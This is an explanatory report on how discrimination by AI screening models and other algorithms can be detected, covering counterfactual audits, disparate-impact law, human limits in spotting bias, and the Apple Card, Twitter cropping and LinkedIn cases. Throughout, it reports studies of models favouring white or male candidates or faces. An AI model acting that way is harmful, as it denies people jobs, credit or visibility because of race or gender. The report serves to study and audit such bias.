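# What one user can notice and what controlled audits reveal about discrimination by AI models

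## Why one decision cannot show discrimination

A screening model is a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that scores, ranks, or accepts and rejects job applications. Courts as well as researchers are now considering whether such models treat applicants differently by race, ethnicity or gender. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026).

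The differences researchers measure are mostly small. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models, and acceptance rates for Black and white names differed by no more than about three percentage points in any of them. A gap of that size is hard for one person to notice from their own cases. Researchers look for it with paired tests, which submit applications that are identical except for a group signal, such as the name, and compare the outcomes.

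### The missing comparison

Suppose a screening model rejects an applicant whose name most American readers associate with Black people. She believes she fits the job posting and suspects that her name counted against her. To say that the model discriminated, she would need to know whether it would have invited her to interview if the same application had carried a name that readers associate with white people. If so, her name made the difference. If the model would have rejected that application too, her name did not change the outcome, even if the decision was poor in other respects.

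Discrimination in this sense is a difference between the actual decision and the decision that the same application would have received with another group signal. *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2020), a study of how to detect discrimination by individual employers, defines Y(b) as the decision on an application with a Black name and Y(w) as the decision on the same application with a white name, where 1 means a callback and 0 means none. The employer has discriminated against that application when Y(w) ≠ Y(b). If an applicant with a Black name is rejected, we know that Y(b) = 0, but we don't know Y(w).

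The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) treats the outcome we cannot observe as missing data, an idea it takes from the statistician Donald Rubin. Each person has a potential outcome under each set of circumstances, but only one of those outcomes happens. The report illustrates this with a Dr. Seuss story about the Sneetches, creatures whose privileges depend on whether they have a star on their bellies. A machine in the story can add or remove the star, so an observer could see how others treat the same Sneetch with and without it. An observer cannot make this comparison with a real person, because no machine can change someone's race.

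American courts use much the same definition. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 Supreme Court decision on sex discrimination, which described a test where a court changes one factor, keeps the rest the same, and asks whether the result would have been different. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) cites a legal formulation in which the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been equal.

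Some scholars, including Kohler-Hausmann (2019) in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, reject the idea of measuring discrimination by changing the race of an otherwise identical person. Mossé and colleagues explain the difficulty behind such objections. If race is a social category, it consists partly of names, schools and work histories. If a researcher changes a man's race from Black to white but leaves "Jamal" and Howard University on his resume, those two details no longer mean what they meant before. So it may be impossible to change race and nothing else. Mossé and colleagues propose treating race as a summary of lower-level features and requiring anyone who claims to have varied race to state which features they varied, so that others can dispute the choice.

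The objection is stronger against a claim about what would have happened "had she been white" than against one about what would have happened "had the application carried another name". Anyone can replace a name in a text file, but what we can learn about race from the replacement depends on what readers infer from the name.

Even if everyone cooperates, no one can rerun a human recruiter's decision to get a second one for comparison. A manager who says he picked people who seemed like good workers may not know why he did so, and *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) doubts that he could say how he would have treated the same applicant had she been of another race or gender. A model, however, can be sent the same application again. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that tests one decision at a time by neutralizing the details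 that stand in for a protected group and measuring whether the outcome changes. The auditor needs query access, meaning the ability to send inputs to the employer's system and see the outputs.

The applicant has no such access and does not know which model the employer uses, what instructions it received or where the cutoff lay. A recruiter sees more decisions, but each concerns a different person with a different history. The employer could run the second version but has no reason to do so in ordinary hiring. The missing outcome of a human decision cannot be observed, but a model can be run on the second version, which makes the tests possible.

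Even if the applicant was plainly the better candidate, her rejection doesn't show discrimination, because models also make errors that have nothing to do with group signals. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gave models pairs of resumes in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the better performers, chose the right candidate in 96% of pairs, and the models did worse when the two resumes were similar. Models also disagree about the same resume. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models were given the same resumes and reached different final judgments on 39% of them. Rejections that another model would have reversed are therefore fairly common, and such a rejection is weak evidence that the applicant's name affected the decision.

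An innocent explanation would not rule out discrimination either. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that the statement "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can give a person grounds to demand that the decision be revoked. It also points out that several such statements can be true of one decision. Even if an employer shows that more work experience would have earned an applicant an interview, a different name might have earned her one too.

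### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a rule is neutral on its face but disadvantages one group without adequate justification. Changing a name can reveal only disparate treatment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, now prohibits both. An employer may not refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". An employer also may not use a practice that causes a disparate impact, unless it shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

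The Duke Power Company provides an example of each. Until Title VII took effect in July 1965, the company employed Black workers at its plant in Draper, North Carolina, only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. This was open disparate treatment. The company then dropped the racial restriction, but required new employees to have a high school diploma and satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests to enter any of the better-paid departments.

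Duke Power's new rule requiring a high school diploma did not mention race. But in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the rule continued to do their jobs satisfactorily without a diploma. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibits requirements that disproportionately exclude Black applicants if the employer cannot show that the requirements relate to job performance, whatever the employer's intent.

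If a screening model applies the diploma rule, changing the applicant's name does not change the decision. The model rejects an applicant without a diploma under either a Black or a white name, so Y(w) = Y(b) for every application, but the rule still excludes Black applicants at a much higher rate. A test that varies only the name can therefore find no difference in a system with a large disparate impact. To find the impact, someone has to compare outcomes for whole groups of real applicants, and then ask whether the job requires the rule.

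The federal government has turned against disparate-impact claims. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. A proposal to rescind them has since gone to the White House for review, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The statute has not changed. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC, that workers can still bring these claims in federal court, and that state agencies can still bring them under many state laws.

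### How a screening model produces a decision

A screening model takes in text and returns text. The software around it combines the employer's instructions, the job description and the application into one request, called a prompt. Gao and colleagues use a very simple setup. They instruct the model to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. The prompt then lists the firm, job title, location and date of the posting, followed by the candidate's profile. The model must answer with one word, yes or no.

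Employers can ask a model to judge candidates in several ways. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six: a yes or no, a grade on an ordered scale, a numerical score, a separate assessment of each qualification, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of several. The study tested four models on 210 resumes for 14 job roles. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did. When a model had to choose between two candidates, its choice depended partly on which resume came first.

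One way to avoid the order problem is to score each resume in a separate prompt and compare the scores afterwards, as *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) does. Other resumes then cannot affect a resume's score. The model gives resume *i* a score sᵢ against a list of criteria for the occupation, and the higher score in any pair determines the preferred candidate.

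The effect of a group signal also depends on the form of the answer. Suppose that the employer invites everyone who scores 70 or more, and that a Black name lowers the score by two points. An applicant who would have scored 85 is still invited, and one who would have scored 50 is still rejected. Only applicants who would have scored 70 or 71 lose an invitation, and their rejections look like any other. In a ranking, the outcome also depends on the other applicants, so the missing decision is the one an applicant would have received under another name against the same competitors.

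### Why the same request can return different answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software then draws a token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

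Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4 for an application. The software draws "yes" 60% of the time at temperature 1, about 69% at 0.5, and about 55% at 2. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, so the applicant should get "yes" every time. At any higher temperature, the same application could get an invitation in the morning and a rejection in the afternoon.

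In practice, commercial AI services are not quite deterministic even at temperature zero, the setting Gao and colleagues used for decisions they describe as deterministic. Thinking Machines, an AI company, explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. The server's load therefore affects the arithmetic behind each answer, sometimes enough to change which token has the highest probability.

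*The Unseen Variable* recounts the company's demonstration, in which 1,000 identical requests to one model at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions. After the engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 completions were the same. A one-word answer should vary less than a long passage, where one changed token can alter everything after it. It should change only for borderline applicants, for whom "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely.

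If answers vary, discrimination has to be defined in terms of probabilities. Kline and Walters say an employer discriminates in filling a job when applications with white names and those with Black names have different probabilities of a callback. They call this definition prospective because an employer who meets it will eventually discriminate against someone, even if that has not happened yet. The definition suits a regulator deciding whom to investigate, but they note that a court typically wants to know whether a particular plaintiff suffered discrimination.

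A single decision is weak evidence about these probabilities. Suppose two models both accept half of applications like hers when the name is white. When the name is Black, one still accepts half and the other accepts 48%, a gap close to the one that Gao and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The fair model rejects her 50% of the time and the biased one 52%. If she first thought the two models equally likely, a rejection should raise her belief that she faced the biased one from 50% to about 51%. An acceptance would lower it by about as much.

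### Three sources of evidence

Because a single decision is nearly uninformative, the evidence has to come from broadly three other sources. A person's impression can show that she experienced a decision as discriminatory, and surveys of many people can show how common that perception is. Outcome records can show that one group fared worse than another, which regulators often express as a ratio of selection rates. A controlled experiment can show that changing a signal of group membership changed the decisions on average.

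Outcome records are weaker evidence of discrimination than an experiment because applicants with different names may also differ in schooling, experience or the jobs they apply for. An analyst can adjust for recorded differences but not for unrecorded ones. The National Research Council compares this problem to a dispute about smoking. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that some people's genes might dispose them both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Researchers dismissed the idea only after finding that, among identical twins, the one who smoked was more likely to get the disease. An experimenter can avoid the problem by assigning names to applications at random, so that on average nothing else differs between the groups.

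Even then, the experimenter learns only an average. The National Research Council states that a randomized experiment cannot identify the effect on one particular person, because once she has received one treatment, nobody can go back and give her the other under identical conditions. This limit is somewhat looser for models, because an auditor with access could submit our applicant's resume a thousand times under each name and estimate how likely the model is to reject her under each. That many repetitions would be impractical with a human recruiter. The estimates would hold for that model with those instructions, and if the employer has changed either one since rejecting her, they may not describe the system that made the decision.

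## What people notice when they look at decisions

A recruiter sees many more decisions than an applicant does, but she may still not notice a difference between groups. Suppose she handles 50 applicants from each of two groups, and her screening model invites 10% of the first group and 8% of the second to an interview. On average, five people from the first group and four from the second get an interview, so the gap of two percentage points amounts to one interview among 100 applicants.

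Chance alone moves the numbers by more than that. When *n* applicants each have a probability *p* of a callback, the number of callbacks has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*), which is 4.5 for the first group and about 3.7 for the second. The variances add, so the difference between the two groups' callbacks has a standard deviation of √8.2, or almost three. The recruiter would see no disadvantage in more than four out of ten such caseloads, because the second group gets more callbacks than the first in 30% of them and the same number in another 13%.

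In the remaining 57% of caseloads, the second group comes out behind, but this is weak evidence of bias. A fair model that invited 10% of both groups would also leave the second group behind 43% of the time. A recruiter who first thought the fair and biased models equally likely should therefore raise her belief in bias only from 50% to about 57%. In four out of ten caseloads from a fair model, the groups differ by at least three callbacks, or six percentage points, in one direction or the other. Telling rates of 10% and 8% apart reliably takes thousands of applications.

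All this assumes that the recruiter keeps a tally by group. If she relies on her impression of the cases as they arrive, what she notices also depends on how the information reaches her.

### How the same figures can look fair or unfair

In 1986, the psychologist Faye Crosby and her colleagues published an experiment on whether people notice discrimination. Gilbert's *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them* describes the design, which several studies shared. Students looked at data from a hypothetical company where sex discrimination was rife in all ten departments. Half received the sex, performance and salary figures in one large table. The other half received the same figures one department at a time and were much less likely to spot the discrimination.

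A low salary in one department can have an innocent explanation, such as a strict manager or a weak year. Someone who reads about the departments one at a time can accept a separate explanation for each and never compare all ten. A recruiter who works through applications over several weeks can miss a pattern in much the same way.

Some patterns are hard to see even within one department. Rutte and colleagues (1994), in *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, gave people the qualifications and salaries of women and men in ten departments. Participants easily detected the unfairness when the better-qualified gender earned less. They had more difficulty when one gender was underpaid but salaries still followed the order of qualifications.

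Suppose the women in a department average ten years of experience and the men eight. If the women earn $48,000 and the men $50,000, the problem is obvious. If the women earn $51,000 instead, the problem is harder to see because they have more experience and also earn more. A reader would have to work out from men's salaries elsewhere in the company that two more years usually bring, say, another $6,000. A screening model that takes two points off an applicant's score for a Black name mostly produces this less visible pattern. A much stronger applicant with a Black name still scores higher than a weaker one with a white name, so the ranking looks sensible.

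More recent experiments suggest that the format also affects which circumstances people take into account. In Heineck and Deutsch's *Beyond the incident* (2024), participants perceived stronger discrimination when the victims had little control, but this trend was significant only when the incidents appeared in a table rather than one after another.

Even a complete table can mislead if it covers only the people who got the job. In *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, Hsee and Li (2022) ran ten experiments in which people saw only one side of the outcome. In one, a school principal hired half of the applicants for teaching jobs. Women made up 20% of the applicants and were as qualified as the men. Some of the 448 participants learned that 20% of those hired were women, and the rest that 20% of those rejected were women.

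These two statements are equivalent, and both imply that women and men had the same 50% chance of a job. But participants judged the principal differently depending on which statement they saw. They used a scale where 5 meant no discrimination, higher numbers meant discrimination against women, and lower numbers meant discrimination against men. The average was 5.64 among those who saw the hired group and 4.53 among those who saw the rejected group.

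According to Hsee and Li, this happens because people overlook the side they haven't seen and expect the side they have seen to be evenly split. A separate sample put the ideal proportion of women close to half on average, although only a fifth of the applicants were women. In another experiment, the effect persisted among the 96% of participants who passed every comprehension question and correctly worked out the missing figures afterwards, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain it. The effect disappeared when Hsee and Li asked participants to calculate the other side before judging, but asking them simply to think about the case made no difference.

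They give an example of two firms that each hire half of their applicants. At firm A, women are 30% of those hired and 10% of those rejected. At firm B, they are 40% and 60%. An observer who sees only the new employees will probably suspect firm A of discriminating against women, because it hired fewer of them. But if each firm had 200 applicants, firm A hired 30 of its 40 female applicants (75%) and 70 of its 160 male applicants (44%), while firm B hired 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men.

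A recruiter who receives only a screening model's shortlist doesn't see the rejected applicants. She has less information than these participants, who knew the make-up of the whole applicant pool and could have worked out that of the rejected group.

### Against the group but not against oneself

Crosby also studied how people judge their own treatment, comparing 182 men and 163 women of similar age, education, training and occupational level. The women earned significantly less on average, and most of them considered sex discrimination a serious social problem. Yet Gilbert reports that only 13 of the 163 felt that both they and women in general were getting less than they should. Crosby and her colleagues call this the denial of personal disadvantage and cite similar findings among Black activists, French Canadians, gay men and minority M.B.A.s.

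Any one of the other 150 women may have been right about her own salary, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them were right when the group earned less than comparable men.

Crosby and her colleagues offer emotional explanations, such as the wish to believe that the world is just and that one's coworkers are decent people. They also found that women who compared themselves with a mostly male group, such as the lawyers at a firm, felt that they suffered discrimination, while those who compared themselves with other women in the field felt satisfied. Comparison with other women can hide discrimination without any self-deception, because a woman who sees only other women's salaries lacks the information that would reveal the gap.

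An applicant rejected by a screening model usually doesn't see anyone else's result. If she assumes the model wasn't at fault, she won't complain, so a lack of complaints about a model is weak evidence that it is fair.

### Hits and false alarms

People can also suspect discrimination where there was none. Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe both this error and the error of missing real discrimination. In this theory, an observer flags a case if the evidence of discrimination exceeds her threshold. The evidence is stronger on average when discrimination occurred, but some nondiscriminatory decisions look more suspicious than some discriminatory ones, so no threshold avoids both errors.

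Signal detection theory separates an observer's ability to recognize a real case from her willingness to report one. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance, in standard deviations, between the averages of the two distributions. Response bias (c) is the position of her threshold for reporting. With a higher threshold, she makes fewer false alarms but misses more real cases.

Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, measured both quantities in people who reviewed pay decisions at an imaginary company. Participants first had to learn from examples how the company awarded raises. Employees had scores on three criteria and deserved a raise if the scores averaged more than 3.5. Participants moved on once they had correctly predicted 18 out of 20 consecutive decisions.

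The researchers then told participants that there had been complaints about bias. They showed each participant 256 more decisions, now with the employee's name and portrait, and asked them to flag any that might be biased. In the first of five studies, which had 247 participants, the supervisors refused a raise to half of the women who deserved one and gave a raise to half of the men who did not. This made 64 of the 256 decisions unjust.

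Average sensitivity was 1.66 and the criterion was 0.15, which Jakob and colleagues interpret as a slight tendency to answer "unbiased". A positive value has that meaning if c is the distance from the midpoint between the two distributions. On that convention, we can convert the figures into rates, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x:

- Hit rate, the share of unjust decisions flagged: Φ(d′/2 − c) = Φ(0.68) ≈ 75%
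- False alarm rate, the share of just decisions flagged: Φ(−d′/2 − c) = Φ(−0.98) ≈ 16%

These are respectable rates, but the value of a flag also depends on how common unjust decisions are. In the recruiter's caseload, one applicant in a hundred lost an interview because of the callback gap. Suppose the true share of unjust decisions were twice that, or 2%, and people with the same hit and false alarm rates reviewed 10,000 decisions.

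| | Unjust decisions flagged | Just decisions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 decisions, 25% unjust | 48 of 64 | 31 of 192 | about 60% |
| 10,000 decisions, 2% unjust | 150 of 200 | 1,600 of 9,800 | about 9% |

Only about one flag in twelve would be correct. The reviewers could reduce false alarms by raising their threshold. With a criterion of 0.8, they would flag only 5% of the just decisions, and about one flag in six would be correct, but they would miss almost half of the unjust decisions. Only greater sensitivity reduces both kinds of error at once, and Jakob and colleagues found that their experimental conditions changed people's thresholds much more readily than their sensitivity.

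Real reviewers would probably do worse than these participants, who knew the rule for a deserved raise, had practiced applying it, and could check each decision against three numbers. A recruiter has no such rule for a resume, and two competent recruiters may disagree about whether an applicant deserved an interview. The supervisors' bias was also very large. Men and women deserved raises equally often, but 75% of the men and only 25% of the women got one. In one respect the task was harder than ordinary review, because Jakob and colleagues chose only employees whose scores were close to the cutoff.

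The participants also had plenty of targets to find, whereas targets in real screening tasks are often very rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. People tend to miss a larger proportion of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of acceptable decisions in a row may become slower to flag a problem in the next one.

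A correct flag in this task means that the supervisors broke the merit rule in that case, but it doesn't show why. Participants had to infer the role of gender from the pattern across many decisions, and the later studies show how much this inference depends on what people already expect.

In the first study, participants were more willing to flag a refusal when the employee was a woman and a raise when the employee was a man. In the second, some participants saw the opposite situation, in which the supervisors favored women just as strongly. For them, the tendency shrank to about zero but did not reverse. Participants also rated the supervisors' bias from 0 (against men) to 4 (against women), with 2 meaning no systematic bias. Bias against women received an average rating of 3.01, while equally strong bias against men received 1.62, which is much closer to neutral.

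The fourth study removed the familiar stereotype. Supervisors assigned trainees to one of two equally respected departments, and their errors again depended on gender, with women wrongly sent only to one department and men only to the other. Participants spotted individual errors better than in the pay studies, with a sensitivity of 2.18, but they hardly noticed the pattern. They rated errors that never occurred as about as frequent as errors that occurred dozens of times. Jakob and colleagues conclude that people learn such a pattern when a stereotype directs their attention to it. If a screening model disadvantages a group that nobody expects it to, reviewers may correct some of its mistakes without noticing that they affect the same group.

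The evidence is limited because all participants were white and the studies covered only gender and one kind of workplace. Men were somewhat more sensitive than women in every study, and the authors suspect this is because of who signs up for online experiments.

### People who work with a biased AI

Employers often respond to concerns about biased screening models by having a person make the final decision. In one survey, 80% of organizations that use AI hiring tools said they reject no one without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). The reviewer could look for bias in the system's training data or in its output.

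Most people fail to see racial bias in training material. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), by Chen, Sundar and colleagues, reports three experiments with 769 participants and a prototype AI system that classified facial expressions. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the materials. In the first experiment, the happy faces among the training images were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black, so a system could learn to treat race as a clue to emotion. In the second, some participants saw only white faces, both happy and sad. The third used these versions, the same versions with the races reversed, and a balanced set, and had equal numbers of Black and white participants.

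Most participants noticed no bias in the training images. Black participants were more likely to notice it, often only when the unhappy faces were all Black. Participants perceived bias when the system classified white people's expressions well and Black people's badly, and they then paid little attention to the images.

The face classifier's errors were visible because anyone can look at a face and judge whether the label is right. Bias in a hiring model's performance is much harder to see, because a reviewer looking at a resume and a rejection can't check the decision the same way, and the rejection may be right.

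Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how people make hiring decisions with help from a biased AI. The 528 participants completed 1,526 hiring scenarios for 16 occupations. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five resumes and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The fifth was unqualified and was included to hide the purpose of the study. Names and memberships in student or ethnic associations signaled race.

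The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its bias. Each participant made one choice without recommendations, one with neutral recommendations, one with moderately biased recommendations and one with severely biased ones. The moderate level of bias came from tests of real models. For high-status jobs with white and Black candidates, for example, the moderately biased recommendations favored the white candidates about 84% of the time. The severely biased recommendations always favored one group.

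Without AI or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and other candidates at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they favored whichever group the AI favored. Under moderate bias, their choices closely matched the AI's. Under severe bias, when the AI always preferred one race, they followed it about 90% of the time. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the University of Washington.

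These participants had little chance of detecting moderate bias, since each saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations. They were choosing candidates and had not been asked to look for discrimination. The experiment therefore measured whether people correct an AI's bias during ordinary hiring, and they mostly did not. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate. People may well overrule a recommendation to reject someone who is clearly the best, but a small penalty for a name matters mainly in close calls, where a reviewer has little reason to disagree with the AI.

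Wilson and colleagues found that the AI's recommendations could sway participants in some conditions even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. Participants who first took an implicit association test, which in this case measured how quickly they paired concepts of race and status, were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotype for the job. Wilson and colleagues also review earlier experiments on whether people reduce an AI's biases or amplify them. The results were mixed, so the size of the effect probably depends on the task and on how the AI presents its advice.

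### What people do notice

People are much better at noticing stereotypes that appear openly in what an AI writes or draws. In the fall of 2023, Penn State held a contest, the Bias-a-Thon, in which students, faculty and staff submitted examples of biased AI output and explained what was wrong with them. *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the 75 valid entries from 52 participants, most of whom had used ChatGPT.

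Entrants noticed that models assumed engineers were men, assigned dishwashing to women, and placed Black students in African-American studies and white students in engineering. They also noticed models that treated Black or Muslim people as criminals or did not portray disabled people as chief executives. One participant found few LGBTQ people in ten love stories, and another found only men in a picture of prize-winning computer scientists. The winning entry was about bias based on appearance, which research had mostly overlooked. Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* reports that models rated people with clear skin as more trustworthy than people with acne, and people with high cheekbones as more employable than people with low ones.

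In interviews with nine of the entrants, most defined bias as a lack of representation, and others as stereotypes and prejudice. Only one described it as an unjustified preference for an outcome or a group, which is the definition closest to discrimination in hiring. A reader can find a stereotype or a missing group in a single story or picture, but she has to compare two answers to find an unjustified preference between applicants. A screening model that replies "yes" or "no" gives her only one answer at a time.

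A striking output can also be an accident. Guo and colleagues point out that each entry rested on a single screenshot, although a model's answers can vary. They therefore ran 66 of the prompts on nine models, 20 times each, and counted 53 as reproducible. Their standard was lenient. A prompt that asked for a choice between two options passed if any of the nine models chose one option more than 70% of the time. If all nine models chose by coin toss, about a third of such prompts would still pass. But chance can't explain most of the results, because four of the models favored one option by about 70 percentage points on average.

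Those preferences are far larger than the gaps Gao and colleagues measured in hiring decisions. A model that picked the white-named candidate in 51% of otherwise identical pairs would favor white names by two percentage points, and a person who tried 20 pairs would most likely see nothing unusual.

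## What complaints and home-made comparisons can show

Some people who suspect an algorithm of discrimination test their suspicion by making a comparison. A husband and wife compare their credit limits, or a woman lists herself as a man on a social network and sees whether her audience changes. Three such cases drew wide attention between 2019 and 2025. None involved hiring, but an applicant or recruiter who tries to test a screening model at home faces the same difficulties.

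### Spouses with different credit limits

Apple launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Goldman Sachs, the issuing bank, decided who received credit and how much. In November a tech entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where most of what either spouse earns belongs to both. A co-founder of Apple responded that he too had received far better terms than his wife, although they shared their accounts and held their assets jointly.

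Comparing spouses in effect controlled for household wealth, but the bank assessed each person individually. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), spouses who complained typically had different credit scores and credit histories. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. The bank did not let cardholders add a partner as an authorized user, so both spouses had to apply and could then compare their limits.

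The department interviewed people who had complained and reviewed several thousand pages of records. It also ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants to estimate how outcomes differed between women and men after adjusting for other recorded characteristics. The department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact. The bank could also explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department, citing factors such as income, debt and missed payments.

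This is much better evidence than the credit limits of two couples, but it has gaps. The department published neither the estimated difference between women and men nor a margin of error, so readers can't tell how small a disparity the analysis would have detected. Because the analysis adjusted for credit histories, it would also miss any disadvantage that works through them. For example, if mortgages are more often in the husband's name, wives build thinner credit histories. The department acknowledged that even lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination.

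The complaints did change how the bank treated its customers. Within days, Goldman Sachs raised both women's limits to match their husbands' and dropped a rule that made new cardholders wait six months to appeal their terms. Federal law requires lenders to explain a denial but not a low limit, so the women had no legal right to learn why their limits were low. The card's website later explained what data the bank uses, and by March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled in a new program that tells declined applicants how to qualify.

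### Faces in a cropped photo

In 2018 Twitter began to automatically crop the photos in users' timelines. A model predicted where people would look first, and the software cropped each photo around the point with the highest score. In September 2020, users posted photos of a lighter-skinned person and a darker-skinned person, and complained that the preview showed only the lighter-skinned one. Others complained that the software cropped photos to show men rather than women, or to show women's chests or legs.

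Two faces in one photo make a better comparison than two spouses, because the model scores both faces at the same time and by the same rule. But the people in the photos differed in more than skin color, and users could choose to share only the striking examples. Uploading the same photo again added no evidence, because the software always picked the highest-scoring point and gave everyone the same crop.

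One user ran a more careful test of 92 trials with faces from a research database and got the opposite result, with the model favoring Black faces over white ones. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, tested the model for the company on a much larger scale. For each comparison, they drew 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photos, placed them side by side, and recorded which photo contained the highest-scoring point. If the model had no preference, each group would have the highest-scoring point half of the time, with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

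Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that the cropping model chose women over men 58% of the time and white people over Black people 54% of the time. White women won 57% of pairs against Black women, and white men won 52% against Black men. So users were right about which race the model favored but wrong about gender. To check the complaint about women's bodies, Yee and colleagues examined 100 photos of each gender. The crop missed the head in at most three photos per hundred, and in those it centered on something like the number on a sports jersey.

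Chance might explain why the 92 trials produced a different result on race. If the model preferred white faces 54% of the time, Black faces would still win a majority in about one in five tests of that size. The background may have mattered more. The user had placed the faces on plain white, where dark skin stands out, whereas most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo alone instead of beside another, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. They call the background explanation speculative, but if it is right, both tests were correct for their own photos.

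Twitter had compared pairs of faces by race and gender before it introduced the model. In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, it conceded that it should have published the method at the same time so that outsiders could reproduce the analysis. In March 2021 it began testing a version of its apps that showed standard photos uncropped, and it later released this version to everyone. Yee and colleagues had recommended abandoning the automatic crop because even a model that chose every group equally often would still take the decision away from the person posting the photo.

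### Posting as a man on LinkedIn

Two entrepreneurs, Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, suspected that LinkedIn was showing their posts to fewer people because they were women. They asked two men to publish the same content at the same time, The Independent reports. Together, the women had more than 150,000 followers and the men about 9,400. *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?* (Davis, 2025) reports that Gallop's post reached 801 people and one of the men's reached 10,408.

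In November 2025, women began changing their own LinkedIn profiles. Journalists collected many of their results, including in Telford's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* and in Fortune (2025).

| User | What she changed | What she reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Gender and the wording of her profile | Impressions quadrupled within a week | Telford |
| Lucy Ferguson | Her name, to Luke, for 24 hours | Impressions up 818% | Fortune |
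| Rosie Taylor | Only the gender setting | People reached up 220% | Fortune |
| "Michelle" (a pseudonym) | Gender, name and writing style | Impressions up 200% | Davis |
| Cass Cooper | Profile of a Black woman, to that of a white man | Reach fell drastically | Telford |

Cooper's reach fell further when she posted as a Black man. Telford reviewed hundreds of posts and comments and also found women and men who had switched and seen no meaningful change.

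LinkedIn denied that gender was the cause. Its head of responsible AI, Sakshi Jain, said that the feed's algorithms do not use age, race or gender to determine a post's visibility. She said LinkedIn's teams had tested "a number of these posts and comparisons" and found that demographic information had not influenced their distribution, according to Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?*. LinkedIn can run the decisive experiment by ranking the same post twice with only the gender field changed. But outsiders have to take its reported result on trust without knowing how many posts it tested or the margin of error.

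The denial also addresses only part of the complaint. A system that never receives a user's gender can still favor a writing style that is more common among men. Cornish asked ChatGPT to make her profile more "male coded", and it replaced "communicator" with phrases about "driving ethical growth". Michelle wrote more simply and directly as Michael, and concluded that the system was not explicitly sexist but treated styles associated with women as less valuable. Because both women changed their gender and their wording at the same time, their results can't separate the effects of the two. Either could have tested the effect of style by changing only the wording.

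A third possibility is that readers respond more to posts with a man's name on them. Social Media Today points out that this would not explain the jumps among users who changed only the gender in their settings and kept the same name and photo.

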